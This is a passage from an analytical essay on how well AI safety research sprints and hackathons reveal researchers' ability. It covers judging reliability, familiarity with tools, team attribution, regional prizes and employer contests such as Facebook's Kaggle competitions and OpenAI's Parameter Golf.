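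Klehe and Anderson found in a laboratory experiment that students worked harder while being watched. They asked each student to spend an hour and a half alone in a room, looking up computer hardware prices on two retailers' websites. The computer also had games and open internet access. About halfway through, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. The 138 students in the analysis spent 70 per cent of their time on the task before the visit, 82 per cent during it and 59 per cent afterwards. Their output rose from 0.65 correct prices a minute to 0.87, then fell back to 0.70. Knowledge of computers and web searching correlated most strongly with output during the visit, at 0.50, compared with 0.33 before and 0.25 afterwards.

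Being watched made the students try harder but did not improve their search strategy. Klehe and Anderson also scored how efficient each student's strategy was, and these scores were slightly higher in the last stretch, when the students were alone again. If deadlines affect researchers in the same way, a sprint will bring out their effort more than their judgement about which experiment to run. This is only a suggestion, because checking prices for five minutes while a stranger watches is very different from a weekend of research.

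Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, had 167 MBA students rate one another's teamwork during a five-day period of maximum performance and during ordinary work in their first term. Knowledge and skills predicted the five-day ratings, and motivation did not improve the prediction. Both predicted the ratings for ordinary work. So even a test longer than a weekend missed the effect of motivation, which mattered over a term. The evidence is limited because the researchers measured motivation for only 79 of the students and studied teamwork on a business course rather than research.

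Sackett complained in 2007 that little research had directly measured how closely typical and maximum performance are correlated. None of the studies above included AI safety researchers, and only follow-up studies of contest performers could show how far the cashiers' result applies to sprints. Work tests have the same problem, because people taking a three-hour coding assessment are also trying as hard as they can. A work trial or a fellowship is more likely to show typical performance, because few people can keep up maximum effort for ten weeks.

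### Time-limited and difficulty-limited tests

A time-limited test has questions that everyone could answer eventually, so the score depends on how many they get through. A test is difficulty-limited if people have time to try every question and the score depends on which ones they can solve at all. Klehe and Anderson's price search was time-limited. They listed 103 products, more than anyone in a trial run had got through in 90 minutes, and no single price was hard to find. The ELK contest was much closer to a difficulty-limited test, because entrants had weeks to work and someone without a good idea after three weeks probably wouldn't have had one after six.

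The same two people can rank differently on the two types of test. Suppose Ana can solve eight of ten problems at 30 minutes each, Ben can solve six at 15 minutes each, and both go straight to the ones they can solve. After two hours Ben has solved six and Ana four, so an employer who ended the test then would hire Ben. After four hours Ana has solved eight and Ben still has six.

Some teams in a research sprint have a poor idea that more time would not improve, and others have a good idea but run out of time. Judges can't always tell these teams apart, because in both cases the report has a thin results section.

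Some organisers think the time pressure is useful. Prince and Josh, two interns at the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, ran a 12-hour AI security hackathon with BlueDot Impact and argue that "the compressed timeframe separates the most talented builders from the rest". They also say that hackathons show diminishing returns much beyond 12 hours, which somewhat weakens their argument. If extra hours add little, most teams have already done what they can by the deadline, so the deadline does little to separate them. The effect would also be hard to see at their event, because they had already interviewed the most promising of more than 160 people who registered and let in about 30. They were looking for start-up founders, and building fast is plausibly a large part of that job. Their claim is an impression, and they give no data on how the fast and slow teams did later.

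Speed on a test can be unrelated to speed at work, even when the test closely resembles the job. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes a 1971 study by Inskeep of three timed tests for sewing machine operators. The tasks were almost identical to parts of the job. One test had operators sew along a set pattern on a production machine running at a reduced speed. The correlations between test times and piece-rate earnings, which depend on how much a person produces, were all close to zero (−0.02, −0.06 and −0.08). However, earnings may have been a poor measure of skill, and most of the job-like tests in Smith's review predicted performance far better.

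Speed also matters in research, because a person who runs two experiments in the time others take for one will learn more in a year. But over a weekend, much of a team's speed depends on whether its members have used the software before.

### How familiar tools become an advantage

In a hypothetical sprint, two teams each have 30 working hours. Team A knows the software and needs four hours to get access to a model, install the libraries and complete one test run. Team B is new to all of it and needs 14. If writing the report takes six hours, Team A has 20 hours for experiments and Team B has 10. If each experiment takes five hours from idea to result, Team A gets four attempts and Team B gets two.

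If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of giving a clear result, Team A, with four attempts, has an 87 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.6⁴). Team B, with two attempts, has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6²). To match Team A, Team B would need a 64 per cent chance on each attempt, because 1 − 0.36² is also 87 per cent. It would therefore have to be far better than Team A at choosing and designing experiments just to look equally good to the judges on Sunday.

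The size of the advantage depends on how long the task lasts.

| Total working hours | Team A's hours after set-up | Team B's hours after set-up | Team B's hours as a share of Team A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 30 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 400 (ten full-time weeks) | 396 | 386 | 97% |

The top row uses the 16 hours that participants averaged at some early AI safety sprints. Team B could not finish its report in that time, so it would be counted among the people who never submit. In a ten-week fellowship, the same ten-hour handicap would hardly matter. This assumes that Team B loses those ten hours only once. In practice, people who know a tool well keep saving a little time every day, but the gap should still shrink as the newcomers learn. AI coding agents may already have cut the set-up time, though entrants also differ in how well they use those.

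Entrants seem to understand this arithmetic. About 350 people took part in AI ATL and submitted 104 projects, but only 16 teams entered the safety track, and Yixiong considered six of their projects solid. One obstacle was that people "want to use their existing stack" (the software tools they already know) and thought they had no comparative advantage in anything new. Most of the other tracks offered a prize for the best use of a particular product, which made staying with a familiar tool even more attractive. A sprint may therefore lose good people before it starts because they expect to be Team B.

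The evidence on where familiarity comes from is better. *Hackathons can mean big business for tech companies* (UBC Sauder School of Business, 2021) describes a study of 1,302 developers and 167 hackathons. Three researchers matched hackathon records from Devpost to participants' GitHub profiles, then analysed the participants' source code to see which software platforms they had adopted. Developers were more likely to adopt a platform if its owner had sponsored the hackathon or if other people at the event had used it before. They also paid close attention to the tools behind winning projects.

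This makes hackathons useful for teaching, since newcomers pick up tools from the people around them, but it makes sprints less useful as tests. Someone who has been to five hackathons arrives with tools learned at each one, while a student in a town without hackathons arrives with none of them. The study measured which tools people adopted, not who won, so it does not show that using familiar tools helps people win prizes. Yan's account of a data hackathon where ready-made data and pre-trained models stood out is more direct evidence, but it covers a single event.

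Psychologists have long had a similar worry about work tests. Smith cites a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino, who suggested that job-like tests may favour people with more experience but not necessarily more aptitude. For tests of people already in a job, Smith suggests taking their level into account and perhaps holding them to different standards. Sprint organisers could similarly ask entrants which of the tools they had used before. A middling report from a team that had never called a language model from code before the sprint might then be more impressive than a good one from people who do it for a living.

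### What sprint organisers can reply

A defender of sprints could answer that finishing something small is a research skill. Many able people fail at research because they take on too much. A team that starts on Friday with a vague worry about deceptive AI and narrows it to one measurement on one model by Saturday has done something researchers have to do repeatedly. Choosing a tractable question is also a research skill, because someone who reliably picks questions they can answer will learn more than someone who spends two years on a question nobody can answer yet.

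This argument is a good reason to take a finished report seriously. But a question that is tractable over a weekend can usually be answered with existing tools, and many of the questions AI safety organisations care about take months to show any sign of progress. A small project also looks the same whether the team cut it down from something bigger or could not think of anything bigger. Apart's two-week follow-up, with its questions about earlier work and limitations, may help distinguish those teams.

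METR's task hackathon partly avoided favoring fast builders, because a slow builder could still earn money for a good specification and be noticed for it. Sprints that score only finished reports give no credit for a good specification alone.

Organisers can say that starter code and mentors narrow the gap on tools. Suppose that with working example code Team B needs six hours to set up and Team A needs three, leaving them 24 and 27 hours to work. A difference that would have decided the prize is now minor. Yixiong recommends example projects and starter code, and the AI ATL organisers also arranged online and in-person mentors and a workshop by Apart on building AI agents and testing them.

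Starter code helps only the teams whose idea fits it. A team with an unusual question has to write its own and is back to 14 hours, so entrants have a reason to pick the questions the organisers had in mind. Starter code therefore makes the event a fairer test of building but a worse test of choosing a question. An organiser who mainly wants to find people with original ideas should be wary of supplying too much of it.

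Workshops and mentors also take time. About 30 people attended each talk or workshop at AI ATL, and some participants complained that these left them less time to build. This matters most for beginners, who most need both the workshops and the building time. Yixiong advises holding such sessions before the hacking begins, which is fairer to beginners if they can spare the extra evening.

Good support also makes it harder to know whose work the judges are marking, because they can't see whether a clever control experiment was the team's idea or a mentor's. Yixiong thinks the track could have had twice as many solid projects if the organisers had been more visible at the venue. If he is right, the quality of the entries depended heavily on the help available. That is fine if the aim is to produce good projects, but a sprint that compares teams from 17 hubs is then partly comparing the support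 at each hub.

Finally, an employer may want people who already know the tools. A new hire who has to run experiments from the first day will be more useful if they need four hours to get started instead of 14. But an employer that mainly wants this could ask applicants which tools they have used, or give them a short coding test. A fellowship that lasts months and includes training has little reason to turn people away over ten hours of set-up.

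## How judging and teamwork shape who wins

A good sprint report wins only if the judges recognize its quality, and the prize goes to the whole team. An employer who recruits winners is therefore relying on the judges' scores and guessing who did the work.

### How marks become a ranking

Product hackathons use some of the biosecurity sprint's four criteria (novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation). TECHNATION Canada's *Challenge stages and deliverables*, written for a 24-hour event, allots 20 points out of 100 to innovation, 30 to technical implementation, 25 to impact and feasibility, and 25 to presentation. The main criterion missing is rigour. A working prototype is a success, but an experimental result that appears once may be luck, so research judges also have to ask whether the team ruled that out.

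Judges at product hackathons often directly reward a good pitch and the use of sponsors' tools. AI Tinkerers' *Judging Criteria for the One-Person Unicorn Hackathon* lists six dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5, including the clarity, story and strength of the live demo. Another dimension is how well the entrant used the partner companies' technology, so familiarity with those tools counts toward the score.

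Bellingcat (2023), an investigative journalism group, told hackathon entrants that code quality and documentation would not count. Its judges asked whether people could install the tool, how well it met its aims and how much it relied on mock-up data. Checking for mock-up data should expose some of the faked demos that frequent hackathon entrants complain about. But researchers need to document their code so that others can check their results, and a win at this event would not show whether someone does that.

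Communication scores can depend on more than whether a project is easy to follow. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI alignment project evaluation criteria*, for projects on an AI safety course, has a five-step scale for communication. A project with a clear question and a clear presentation gets three. Five requires "something special about the presentation", such as an unusually engaging or well-designed format, so a careful writer with no interest in design would probably score no higher than four.

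Organisers usually combine the criteria into one number, which hides differences that an employer might care about. Suppose the criteria have equal weight, and Team A gets 5 for novelty, 4 for impact, 2 for rigour and 5 for clarity, while Team B gets 5 for rigour and 3 for everything else. Team A wins 16 to 14, but an employer looking for careful experimenters should talk to Team B first, and would need the separate marks to know that.

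Organisers also choose how many judges read each entry. HACC, a coding challenge run by Hawaii's state government, assigns two technical judges to each submission and turns their points into a percentage of the possible total. Assuming a maximum of 30 points per judge, an entry given 25 and 23 would score 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent.

At a large sprint, no judge can read everything. If 100 teams each needed three judges, each member of a 40-person panel would read seven or eight entries. A team's score then depends partly on whether it gets strict or generous judges. Organisers can reduce this effect by comparing each mark with that judge's average, but an average over eight entries is only a rough guide to strictness, because the judge may have drawn eight weak ones.

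Missing marks make this worse. In November 2025 Midnight, a blockchain project, used a new scoring model at a London hackathon with 48 submissions. Lee writes in *Correcting the Midnight Summit Hackathon Scoring Process* that the model allowed incomplete and inconsistent data from judges, so the organisers misranked some teams and failed to advance some outstanding projects. Lee gives no example, but suppose a strict judge gives Team A 6 and a generous judge gives it 9, for an average of 7.5. If the generous judge gives Team B 8.5 and the strict judge never submits a mark, Team B ranks higher, although the only judge who scored both teams preferred Team A. Midnight let the awards stand and invited every team to a second event to finish its project.

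Ties are common too. Three judges scoring four criteria from 1 to 5 can produce only 49 different totals, so a sprint with 216 reports must have many ties, though fewer near the top. An organiser looking for researchers could break ties on rigour.

Prize categories also affect who wins. Midnight gave one overall award, four for particular tracks, and two that it called Hacker's Choice and DevRel's Choice. In *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, a report on a workshop for hackathon researchers and organisers, Pe-Than and Nolte (2018) pass on the advice to give more awards than entrants expect. This is meant to motivate people and probably does, but each extra category makes a win weaker evidence of ability. If one track has 40 entries and another has 10, with one prize each, an average team is four times as likely to win in the smaller track.

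### How much judges disagree

When two judges score the same reports independently, the correlation between their marks, *p*, is the reliability of one judge. If *p* is 0.3, we can think of 30 per cent of the variation in one judge's marks as real differences between reports and 70 per cent as noise from the judge's tastes, mood and mistakes.

When *k* judges mark each report and the organisers average the marks, the real differences stay the same size but the noise shrinks to 0.7/*k*, because one judge's errors partly cancel another's. The real share of the variation is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/*k*). Rearranging this for any *p* gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

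reliability of *k* judges = *k·p* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*p*)

With three judges and a *p* of 0.3, this is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56.

Low reliability limits how well a mark can predict anything else. The correlation between the average mark and the real quality of the report is the square root of the reliability, here 0.75. The mark cannot correlate more strongly than that with later research performance, because the rest of the variation in marks is noise.

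| Judges per report | Reliability if *p* = 0.1 | Reliability if *p* = 0.3 | Reliability if *p* = 0.5 | Highest possible correlation if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The limit that noisy judging puts on prediction is usually not the main problem. If the real quality of a weekend report had a correlation of 0.4 with later performance (an invented figure), the observed correlation would be 0.30 with three judges and 0.36 with ten. Adding more judges can't raise it above 0.4.

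Noise in the judging affects the exact order more than whether a top team is good. In a sprint with 216 reports, three judges each, a *p* of 0.3 and marks that follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring report would on average be about as good as the real fourth-best, and it would almost certainly be in the real top fifth. A report that only just scored in the top fifth would have a little over one chance in three of being in the real top fifth, and one that beat 60 per cent of the others would still have about one chance in six. An employer can therefore be fairly confident in the winner, but should be much less confident about turning down the team in 50th place.

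Almost nobody publishes data on how much hackathon judges agree. One exception is a small test in *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Two people with experience of organising, entering and judging hackathons each scored the same 30 randomly chosen projects from 1 to 5 for novelty and usefulness. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 for novelty and 0.53 for usefulness when scores were grouped into high (4 or 5) and the rest. It fell to 0.04 and 0.12 when the scores had to match exactly.

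The lowest figures slightly understate agreement, since they treat a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5. The sample was also small, at thirty projects, and the raters worked from project descriptions instead of full research reports. Still, the raters were experienced and barely agreed about what was new. That is worrying for research sprints, because their judges also score novelty. If we treat 0.18 as a rough value for *p*, it would take about six judges to make novelty marks as reliable as those from three judges when *p* is 0.3.

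Novelty is probably easier to judge within a narrow field. For example, an expert on refusals in language models will know whether someone has already tried an idea. The biosecurity sprint drew some judges from the sponsors of its four tracks. But an expert in one track may be a poor judge of another, so organisers have to match judges to entries.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that judges make independent errors. If every judge slightly overrates projects with attractive graphs, averaging 20 judges' scores will not remove the bias, and the judges may agree closely while all making the same mistake.

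Language models used as judges may also agree with one another without being accurate. Falk and colleagues had four small open models score more than 21,000 hackathon projects. On the sample of 30, Llama and Prometheus agreed on novelty with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the humans. But the models were often too optimistic. For example, Llama wrote that a project with an almost empty description offered a feasible solution. The largest of the four had only nine billion parameters, and today's far stronger models might not make that mistake. Organisers would still need to compare the models' scores with those of good human judges to check that they are accurate.

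### What goes with winning

The same researchers carried out the largest analysis of who succeeds at hackathons. They collected 193,353 projects from Devpost, a website where hackathon entrants post their work, and analysed the 10,363 that had enough usable code. Of these, 3,148 had won something. The researchers called 619 of the winners "creative" because the projects included data files and combined software packages that rarely appear together. The results below cover only those 619, so they describe winning with unusual code, not winning in general.

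Among individual traits, the number of hackathons that team members had already won was the strongest predictor of winning. This could mean that the same able people keep winning, or that they have learned what judges like. The result may also be partly circular, because the researchers had only a single snapshot of Devpost, so the count of past wins probably includes the win they were trying to predict.

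People who had entered more hackathons overall were less likely to have a creative project when other factors were controlled for, but those who had entered repeatedly with the same team were more likely to. This suggests that winning depends partly on the team, whose members already know who is good at what and don't have to spend the first night finding out. Larger teams also did slightly better, although none of the 42 teams with more than eight members had a creative project.

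Falk and colleagues also conclude that competition helps, since teams with many rivals and few prizes had more creative projects. This is odd, because they counted a project as creative only if it won, and fewer prizes mean fewer winners. A likely explanation is how they measured competition, which they describe as the ratio of winning places to teams. If they used the ratio in that form, higher values mean less competition, and their result may only mean that teams win more often when there are more prizes. A similar problem may explain their advice that events of 60 to 80 people produce the most creative work.

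The analysis gives only weak evidence that winners are unusually original. About four in five winning projects did not count as creative. To tell whether judges favoured unusual code, we would also need to know how common it was among losing projects. Winning was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether outsiders could still open the project's code.

Nobody seems to have measured how much presentation alone affects a hackathon result, and the available sources are mostly rules and warnings. CodeCrunch Global warns entrants in its *Hack University Hacker Guide* that weak packaging or presentation can hurt even strong technical work, because its six categories count about equally. Under TECHNATION Canada's weights, a team that gets 10 points for its pitch when a rival gets 20 has to make up those 10 points elsewhere, for example by scoring 28 out of 30 for technical implementation when the rival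 gets 18.

The presentation of a written report can affect its other marks too. Judges can credit a control experiment only if they notice it, so a team that buries one in an appendix may lose marks for rigour as well as clarity. This is partly fair, since researchers have to explain their work.

Organisers could easily measure how much presentation affects scores. After a sprint, an editor could improve the writing and design of 20 reports without changing any results. One panel would score the originals and another the rewritten versions. If the rewritten versions got higher marks for rigour, the judges would partly be scoring the writing. The same test would show whether AI writing tools, which many entrants now use, are raising scores even when the research is no better.

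### The Global South hackathon

At the June 2026 hackathon, a project could win a prize over a higher-scoring one from another region, because Apart set the number of winners for each region and the regions had different numbers of entries. The counts below come from a table in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, added up by region.

| Region | Winning places | Reports from hub cities | Hub reports per winning place | Hub reports in the top fifth of all entries |
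|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 3 | 45 | 15 | 14 (31%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 52 | 26 | 10 (19%) |
| Africa | 1 | 32 | 32 | 6 (19%) |

Among hub reports alone, African teams faced about twice as many rivals for each place as Latin American teams. The other 87 reports came from elsewhere and included four of the six winners, one of them a Colombian team that took part remotely from Cali. So teams could win without a hub's mentors, food and company, though people who enter alone from home may have more experience.

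Some high-scoring reports won nothing. The only report from Da Nang, Vietnam, placed in the top 5 per cent of all 216 but received neither a prize nor an honourable mention. A report from Cape Town received a mention, although none from that hub placed in the top 5 per cent. Regional prizes are a reasonable way to encourage people in places with few AI safety researchers, but an employer who wants the highest scorers would need to ask for the scores.

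Scores may not be comparable across regions. On the Bengaluru hub's page, Electric Sheep and Apart Research promised entrants that judges from organisations in their own region would review their work. If Apart followed this plan, different panels scored the Latin American and Asian reports, and a more generous panel would have put more of its region's reports in the top fifth. Local judges would also more easily see why local subjects matter. One of the winning Bogotá reports was about drone attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia, and almost all the judges the Bogotá organiser recruited were Colombian or lived there.

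Six of Bogotá's 11 reports placed in the top fifth, which still looks striking because the number expected by chance is 2.2. If each report independently had a one-in-five chance of placing there, a hub with 11 reports would do this well only about 1 per cent of the time.

But Bogotá stands out because it did well. If all 17 hubs had equally able entrants and each had about a 1 per cent chance of such a result, the chance that at least one would get it would be up to about 18 per cent. The real figure is lower, because hubs with only one or two reports could not get such an unlikely result. The organiser could also have chosen the top 5 or 10 per cent, and his hub was one of the few to publish a detailed account.

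Luck alone is therefore a possible explanation, but not a very good one. Another is the mentoring that Bogotá's teams had all weekend, from six people in person and three online. However, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, by AI Safety México, also describes active mentoring throughout, with six mentors for 19 teams. Only one of those 19 reports placed in the top fifth, compared with about four expected by chance. Four placed in the top half, compared with nine or ten expected, and a result that poor would also happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The mentors may have differed in quality, but having them all weekend was clearly not enough for teams to place well.

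The more important difference was probably who took part. Bogotá's organiser had turned away about two-thirds of his applicants, while the Mexican hubs aimed at beginners, mostly students and people early in their careers. If that explains the gap, the Bogotá result is evidence for screening applicants at least as much as for running sprints. The organiser says the extra question on his application form predicts the quality of submissions better than credentials do. He has the answers and could get the scores to check this, but only 25 people submitted, so he could estimate the strength of the link only roughly.

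Apart did not always follow the prizes when choosing fellows either. It accepted a Mexican project on protecting a middle power's sovereignty into its fellowship programme, although Colombian teams had won all three Latin American places. Fellowship staff may have cared more than the judges about a topic or a team's potential. Apart could learn a lot by comparing how fellows from winning teams and fellows from other teams do later.

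### What a win says about each member

Nine people wrote the four Bogotá reports that won prizes or honourable mentions. Andres Mosquera wrote one alone, a study of which reasoning steps lead a model towards socially biased answers. The others had two or three authors each. An employer reading Mosquera's report knows that he made the decisions, apart from any help he had from mentors or software, but can't tell who did what in the other three from the names alone.

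In a simple model, team members contribute equally, the report's quality is the average of their ability, and people team up at random. The correlation between the report's quality and one member's ability is then 1/√*n* for a team of *n* people, or 0.58 for a team of three and 0.45 for a team of five. If three judges with a *p* of 0.3 score the report, the correlation between the score and one member's ability is 0.43 for a team of three, 0.34 for a team of five, and 0.75 for someone working alone. If people choose teammates of similar ability, with a correlation of 0.3 between members, the correlation for a team of three rises from 0.43 to about 0.55.

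Team members rarely contribute equally. If one person had the idea and ran the experiments while the others wrote the introduction, the report is strong evidence of one member's ability and almost no evidence of the others', and an outsider doesn't know who did what. An able person can also join a weak team on Friday night and share its low score.

When someone enters alone, it is clear who did the work, but they have far fewer hours than a team. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the announcement for a 2024 sprint on AI and democracy, allowed teams of one to five. If each person works 16 hours, a team of five has 80 hours to a solo entrant's 16, though the team loses some of that to coordination. Organisers who want to encourage solo entries could give them a separate prize.

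The easiest way to find out who did what on a team is a contribution statement. Before the results come out, each member would privately write a few lines about what they did, without knowing whether there will be any credit to claim. If two people both say they designed the main experiment, the organiser can follow up with them. The code's change history is a useful check, but it doesn't show who had the idea, and it is misleading when a whole team works on one laptop.

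Short individual interviews are better because a person who did the work can usually explain why the team chose one comparison over another, what it tried first, and which result they trust least. A mentor at the Guadalajara hub noticed something like this in the final presentations, where teams could "point to where their solution broke". In a team presentation, though, the best-informed member can answer for everyone. Interviewing each member of the 13 recognised teams for 20 minutes would take about 13 hours if the teams averaged three people.

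An organiser can also give each team member the same small follow-up task, such as planning the next experiment after seeing a result that contradicts the team's report. Everyone then starts from a project they know, which makes it harder for one person to do the work for the others. The extra task takes more of people's time.

Interviewing only the winners would miss the able people on weaker teams. Organisers could also interview a few people chosen at random from the middle of the ranking. If several of them were as impressive as the winners, that would suggest that the marks were noisy or that team scores had hidden strong individuals.

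When people enter more than once, their results give some information about individual ability without any extra assessment. Someone who does well in three sprints with three different teams is probably good, because the teammates and judges changed each time. The same record with a fixed team is mainly evidence that the team is good, and an employer hiring one member might not get the same results.

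## What employers have learned from hiring through hackathons and contests

Companies that hire through contests are well placed to learn whether contests pick good people, because they can watch their hires work for years. Facebook, Walmart and OpenAI have all recruited this way. Public accounts describe their contests in detail but contain almost nothing about how the people hired did on the job.

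### Facebook's and Walmart's contests on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where companies post data and a prediction problem, and anyone can compete to make the most accurate predictions. Facebook first used it to hire in 2012. It gave entrants a map of who followed whom on an unnamed social network, with some links deleted, and asked them to predict the missing ones. According to the rules, which the listings site Mladiinfo reprinted, entrants had to compete alone, and Facebook would read the top participants' code before deciding whom to interview.

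Applicants for the job still needed a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field, or at least four years in a similar role, so a self-taught student could have won the contest without qualifying for the job.

Facebook set a different problem each time. In the second contest, which ran for four weeks in late 2012, entrants received a route that had once been the best path for data across the internet and estimated the chance that it was still the best on five later maps (KDnuggets, 2012). In the third, which Lopez (2013) reported at its launch, entrants had to predict the tags on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and Facebook offered to consider winners for an interview. All of these problems resemble work that a data scientist at a social network might do. Because entrants competed alone, Facebook did not have to guess who had done what in a team.

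It is hard to say how many people took part. *Case Study*, a summary of Kaggle's own account of its work for Facebook, reports that the first contest drew 3,550 entries in 35 days, or about 100 a day. Dice's *Facebook Recruiting Competition Interest Wanes* (2013) said the third was getting about 14 a day and projected 1,568 by the end. But Dice, a jobs site, published these figures less than a week after the contest opened, when most people had barely started. It also treated every entry as a potential job candidate, although people on Kaggle can submit many times.

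Dice suggested that data scientists were in such demand that they might not need a contest to get an interview. If so, Facebook's contests would have appealed most to people who had trouble getting interviews in other ways, including both capable people with unusual backgrounds and people whom employers had good reason to reject.

Kaggle says Facebook hired participants from every one of these contests. The summary doesn't include the number of hires, which could be as low as one per contest, or any information about how those people performed afterwards.

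Walmart ran a similar contest in early 2014, which Portland State University's *Kaggle-Walmart Sales Forecasting* describes as a recruiting competition for job-seekers. Entrants used 33 months of past sales to forecast weekly sales for each department in 45 stores, up to 39 weeks ahead. Errors in the main holiday weeks counted five times as much as those in other weeks. *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer, 2019) reports that the contest drew 690 people. Bojer read the methods that nine of the top ten had posted.

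Five of the top eight entrants in Walmart's forecasting contest did well with simple methods that lined up the holidays from one year to the next. The top four did not use the additional data on things like fuel prices and unemployment. The winner's main advantage was estimating seasonal patterns more accurately by combining information from different stores. Unlike the data hackathon that Yan described, this contest seems to have rewarded understanding the data more than having good tools ready. Walmart would presumably have wanted forecasters who knew when a simple method was enough. Bojer studied forecasting and did not look at whom Walmart hired.

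Kaggle's scoring also partly guards against luck. During a contest, the site ranks people publicly on one part of the hidden answers, and at the end it ranks them on another part. Bojer takes the Walmart winner's first place in both rankings as a sign that the win was not a fluke. In *Getting into Top 10 in Kaggle Facebook Recruiting Competition*, Srivastava describes doing reasonably well in the public ranking of a later Facebook contest, on spotting bots among bidders, and then being disappointed by the final one. An employer who had invited the leaders the day before the final ranking would have invited some of the wrong people. A research sprint has no second ranking unless its organisers pay for a second panel of judges.

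Facebook used longer tasks that resembled the job to choose whom to interview, but it used the Hacker Cup, a contest of short algorithmic puzzles, to meet programmers. In 2013 more than 12,000 people from 126 countries entered, according to Facebook (2013), and after three online rounds 26 of them flew to California for the final. In SmartCompany's report on one of the finals, Facebook engineer David Alves said the event was not meant for recruitment, although it let the company talk to talented programmers and encourage them to apply. In that contest, the people who solved the most problems in the shortest time advanced.

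### What the vendors' figures measure

The best reported results from hiring through hackathons come from companies that sell them. ChallengeRocket, which runs recruiting contests for employers, worked with an unnamed recruitment agency that typically filled 20 to 60 technical posts at a time. *Hackathon-based Tech Recruitment Case Study* (Florczak, 2016) reports that the share of the agency's interviewed engineers hired by clients had fallen from 10 to 6.5 per cent, then rose to 16 per cent in its latest project with ChallengeRocket. The agency filled 80 per cent of the posts in that project in 20 days and the rest within 30.

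If these figures are right, the agency saved a lot of work, because filling 40 posts would take about 615 interviews at a rate of 6.5 per cent and only 250 at 16 per cent. But the rate is only the share of candidates the client accepted, and a client who badly needs staff accepts more of them. Florczak does not say how any of the new engineers performed in the job.

He also compares one project with the agency's own past, instead of with similar posts filled through job advertisements at the same time. ChallengeRocket changed the agency's processes as well as running hackathons, so the hackathons may not explain all of the faster hiring. The two hiring times also cover different kinds of job. Some senior posts had taken more than 60 days under the old method, while the 20 days cover most posts in one project, and Florczak doesn't say how senior those were.

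HackerEarth's *How to attract quality talent through hackathons* (2019) makes a similar case for speed and cost. HackerEarth, which sells hackathon software, says that filling a post takes 36 days on average and that a hackathon cuts this to 28. But the 28 days cover only organising the event, inviting ideas and shortlisting. In the company's own instructions, interviews and job offers come after that, so hiring through a hackathon may not be faster.

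HackerEarth puts the average cost of a hackathon at $4,000 and of a conventional hire at $4,425, so the saving depends on how many people an employer hires. Four hires from one hackathon cost $1,000 each, but a single hire saves only $425, which the cost of interviews could easily cancel out. HackerEarth also cites a survey in which 20 per cent of hackathon participants thought the events helped them find new job opportunities. The most common reason for taking part was enjoyment, so some of the best entrants may not want the job.

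HackerEarth lists quality of hire first among five ways to judge recruitment, but its only support for hackathons on this measure is the argument that they are meritocratic. An employer could test whether hackathons produce better hires by filling 80 similar posts, half through a hackathon and half through ordinary applications, then asking managers who don't know how each person was hired to rate everyone after a year. Even this might not settle the question. For example, 28 of the 40 hackathon hires might get a good rating, compared with 20 of the other 40. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 9 per cent of the time.

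### OpenAI's Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had to train the best small language model they could. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes together, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. OpenAI scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. A lower score is better, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well.

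OpenAI said on its launch page, *Parameter Golf*, that it had designed the challenge to find researchers and engineers it would want to hire, and that it might invite standout participants to interview. The company planned to hire a small group of early-career researchers in June, according to Mintlify's *What is Parameter Golf?*, a guide to the contest.

In *Want a Job at OpenAI?*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, Sherry reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thinks it is easier for a creative person to learn the technical side of machine learning than for a technical expert to learn to be creative. Will DePue, a researcher at the company, said the contest was meant to find people who try "weird and interesting and exciting things". Both men spoke from experience and offered no data on past hires.

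OpenAI was more cautious in the contest's terms, where it called the leaderboard "for entertainment purposes only" and said it would offer any opportunities at its own discretion, regardless of ranking. It also excluded residents of some countries, including Argentina and Brazil, and anyone whose employer forbade taking part.

The cost of computing could have kept out people without a laboratory behind them, so OpenAI and the cloud company Runpod offered up to $1 million in credits. Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that people redeemed 2,700 credit codes and used $249,550 of computing. With about 1,100 participants, that is roughly $227 each, more than five times what Apart says it spends per person on a hackathon. If every code went to a different person, about 1,600 people took credits without submitting anything, though some may have redeemed more than one code. The codes were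 worth $25, $500 or $1,000, so people with the smallest could try far fewer ideas than those with the largest.

### What the leaderboard rewarded

It was hard to judge each person's contribution from the final scores, because every submission was public and people built on one another's work. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, collected 2,037 submissions from the contest's public code repository. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, an improvement of 13.6 per cent, although a single technique rarely improved a score by more than 1 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came in the first six days, much of it from fixing weaknesses that OpenAI had deliberately left in its starting model.

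Someone who joined in the last week could therefore copy the best public entry, make a small change and rank near the top. Runpod gives the winner's score as 1.0565. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that the best verified score at the deadline was 1.058, less than 0.2 per cent worse. The winner may have contributed a great deal earlier, but employers can't tell that from the final score.

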